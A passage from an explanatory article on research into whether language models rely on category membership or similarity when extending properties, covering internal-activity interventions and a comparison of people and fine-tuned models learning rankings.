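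| Vehicle, from text | Car 0.85, sled 0.70, hot-air balloon 0.59 | Headlight 0.82, spinach 0.11, calzone 0.09 |

The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, all trained to follow instructions. They answered 84–90% of questions correctly when the non-members came from the text measure, and 79–85% when they came from people's choices. On average, all four preferred "yes" for category members, including dissimilar ones. They usually preferred "no" for similar non-members, although Llama 3 leaned towards "yes" for those that came from people's choices.

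Similarity also affected the answers. Its correlation with the probability of "yes" was 0.26–0.42 for the text measure and 0.59–0.68 for the measure based on people's choices. These correlations probably exaggerate the effect. Members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are, so even a model that used only category membership would show some correlation. Comparisons among members alone, and among non-members alone, are better evidence. In both groups, the models on average gave "yes" a higher probability when the pair was more similar.

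Similarity makes a model more likely to extend a property of birds correctly to eagles and wrongly to bees. It can also make the model wrongly deny the property to a less typical bird.

Rodriguez and colleagues also reversed the questions. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds in general are. A measure of similarity between robins and birds is the same in both directions, so a model relying on it should give the same answer both times. The larger Gemma changed its answer from "yes" to "no" in 49% of cases and the smaller one in 24%, and the other two models fell in between. These rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a different prompt, the smaller Gemma changed its answer 55% of the time.

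### Changing the model's internal activity

Correlations can't show whether a model uses category membership and similarity separately, so Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search to change the activity inside the models.

The method uses two questions with different answers, for example one about birds and orchids, where the answer should be "no", and one about birds and robins, where it should be "yes". The researchers record the model's activity on the robin question at one layer and one word, then copy part of it into the same place while the model processes the orchid question. If the copied part represents category membership, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

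The right part is hard to find because a model needn't store membership in any single number. For example, the activity might consist of two numbers whose sum represents membership and whose difference represents something else. If the activity is (1, 1) for orchids and (4, 2) for robins, the method should change (1, 1) to (3, 3), which has the robins' sum of 6 but keeps the orchids' difference of 0. Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, so the researchers train a program to find the combinations that change the answers as the membership hypothesis predicts. They then measure how often the intervention has the predicted effect on new pairs of questions.

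The interventions had the strongest effect in the middle layers of Mistral and the larger Gemma, around the end of the word being judged, such as "robins". As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same program to make the models answer with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". This always worked less well, so the method wasn't simply forcing the models to give whatever answer it was trained to produce.

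They then tested the membership interventions on pairs where membership and similarity conflict, such as unusual birds and bird-like non-birds. The table shows each model's best result.

| Model | Text measure: all pairs | Text measure: conflicting pairs | People's choices: all pairs | People's choices: conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 81% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 85% | 83% | 65% |
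| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 82% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The interventions worked less well when similarity pointed to the wrong answer, especially with similarity based on people's choices. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled".

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the models probably made more mistakes on the conflicting pairs. If a model already treats a bee as a bird, copying its activity will copy that mistake too, even if the researchers have found the right part of the activity. The results show that the part they found isn't independent of similarity, but the researchers may also have missed a different combination of numbers that represents membership more cleanly.

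Their reversed questions provide some evidence that the larger Gemma uses more than similarity. They took interventions that had changed "no" to "yes" and applied them to the same pairs in reverse order. Interventions at the end of the word being judged produced "yes" only 7–8% of the time in the larger Gemma, compared with 71–77% in the smaller one. The larger model's activity at that point therefore depended on the direction of the inference, which similarity alone doesn't provide.

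### People judging categories and ranks

People don't always follow the category rule either. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their results with experiments that Steven Sloman published in 1998. His participants were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that people might judge similarity instead of consulting a stored tree of categories.

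Rodriguez and colleagues point out that he never tested non-members such as bats. People might use category membership to decide whether a property applies and similarity to decide how confident to be. The language models' average answers look much like this pattern. Asking people about bats and bees as well as penguins would show whether their answers do too.

Han and McClelland (2025), in the more recent *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and language models the same invented rankings of five famous Americans by chess skill to learn. Learners saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, with the two names always in the same order. The test included reversed statements and comparisons between people who weren't neighbours.

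Einstein was above Elvis Presley in half of the rankings and below him in the other half. In the second half, the learned facts imply that Presley is the better player, but what people associate with Einstein suggests the opposite. Inference and association therefore conflict, although the association comes from prior expectations and not from similarity between the two men.

Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and analysed data from the 54 who had learned the statements well enough. They also fine-tuned three language models with 67 to 70 billion parameters, and all three models learned the statements perfectly.

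| Learners | Einstein above Presley | Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 78.5% | 72.8% |

People did well on every type of question. The fine-tuned models scored at chance on the reversed statements, in line with the reversal curse, but did better on comparisons between the top and bottom of the ranking. Han and McClelland suspect that the people at the two ends are easier to learn about. The person at the top wins every comparison in the training statements, so a model could answer by linking his name with "better", without chaining inferences.

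They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that prior expectations influenced the models more than the people. The unexpected rankings lowered the models' accuracy by about 6 percentage points and people's by about 5. Only the models' drop was statistically significant, but there were many more model runs than participants. Also, only 69% of people learned the unexpected rankings well enough to be included, compared with 81% for the expected ones. That difference wasn't significant either, but excluding the people who struggled could have hidden part of the effect on people.

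The best participants seem to have reorganised what they learned into a complete ranking. Those who said they had kept one in mind were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others. When Han and McClelland put such a ranking in the prompt of Llama 3.1 70B, the model answered every question correctly. The fine-tuned models had learned the same facts, but apparently not in a form that let them make these comparisons.

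### When similarity is a reasonable guide

Sloman's participants weren't necessarily making a mistake. "Birds are daxable" could be a general statement with exceptions, like "birds fly", in which case it is sensible to be less sure about penguins than about robins. Doubt about penguins would be an error only if the statement meant that every bird is daxable. Rodriguez and colleagues' questions don't specify which meaning is intended, so some of the models' uncertainty about unusual members may have been reasonable.

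This fits the view of Lampinen and colleagues that association is a real form of generalisation. Chan and colleagues note that comparing a new case with known examples across all their features is useful when there are too few examples to reveal a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues add that a rule can be applied too widely, which is a problem when the data contains many rare cases.

Whether similarity leads to a mistake depends on the question:

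| Question | Answer from the general rule | Answer from similarity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do robins have wings? | Yes, because birds do | Yes, because sparrows do | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes, because birds do | Doubtful, because penguins differ from most birds that fly | No |
| Do whales have gills? | No, because mammals don't | Yes, because sharks do | No |
| What is 47 + 48? | 95 | About 94, because 47 + 47 is 94 | 95 |

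Penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly, and similarity can do better than the rule here, but only if the learner knows what sets penguins apart, such as their flippers. If it knows only that they have feathers and a beak, similarity will suggest that they fly.

Similarity can mislead on look-alikes such as whales, which resemble fish but are mammals. The rule does better on these cases because it uses the one fact that matters and ignores shape and habitat. In arithmetic, similarity gives a good estimate because neighbouring sums have nearly the same answer, but addition requires an exact result.

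The relevant kind of similarity also depends on the property. Rodriguez and colleagues note that bears and whales are likely to share biological features because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might share hunting behaviour because both are predators. A model that used the same overall measure of similarity for every property would be wrong about one kind of property or the other. With an invented word like "daxable", neither people nor models can tell which kind of similarity is relevant.

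Similarity is least reliable in a new domain, where features that went together in training no longer do. A rule-based learner can also fail there if more than one rule fits the training data. In the cue-conflict condition, a learner that has seen only green diamonds and purple circles can't know whether colour or shape determines the name. Adding a purple diamond to the training data lets a rule-based learner work out which one does, but makes no difference to an exemplar-based learner.

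This matters in practice when a system must handle combinations of features that are rare in the training data as accurately as common ones. Dasgupta and colleagues discuss this as a problem of fairness towards under-represented groups. They report an example in which knowing how a model generalises let them change the training data and improve the model's performance.
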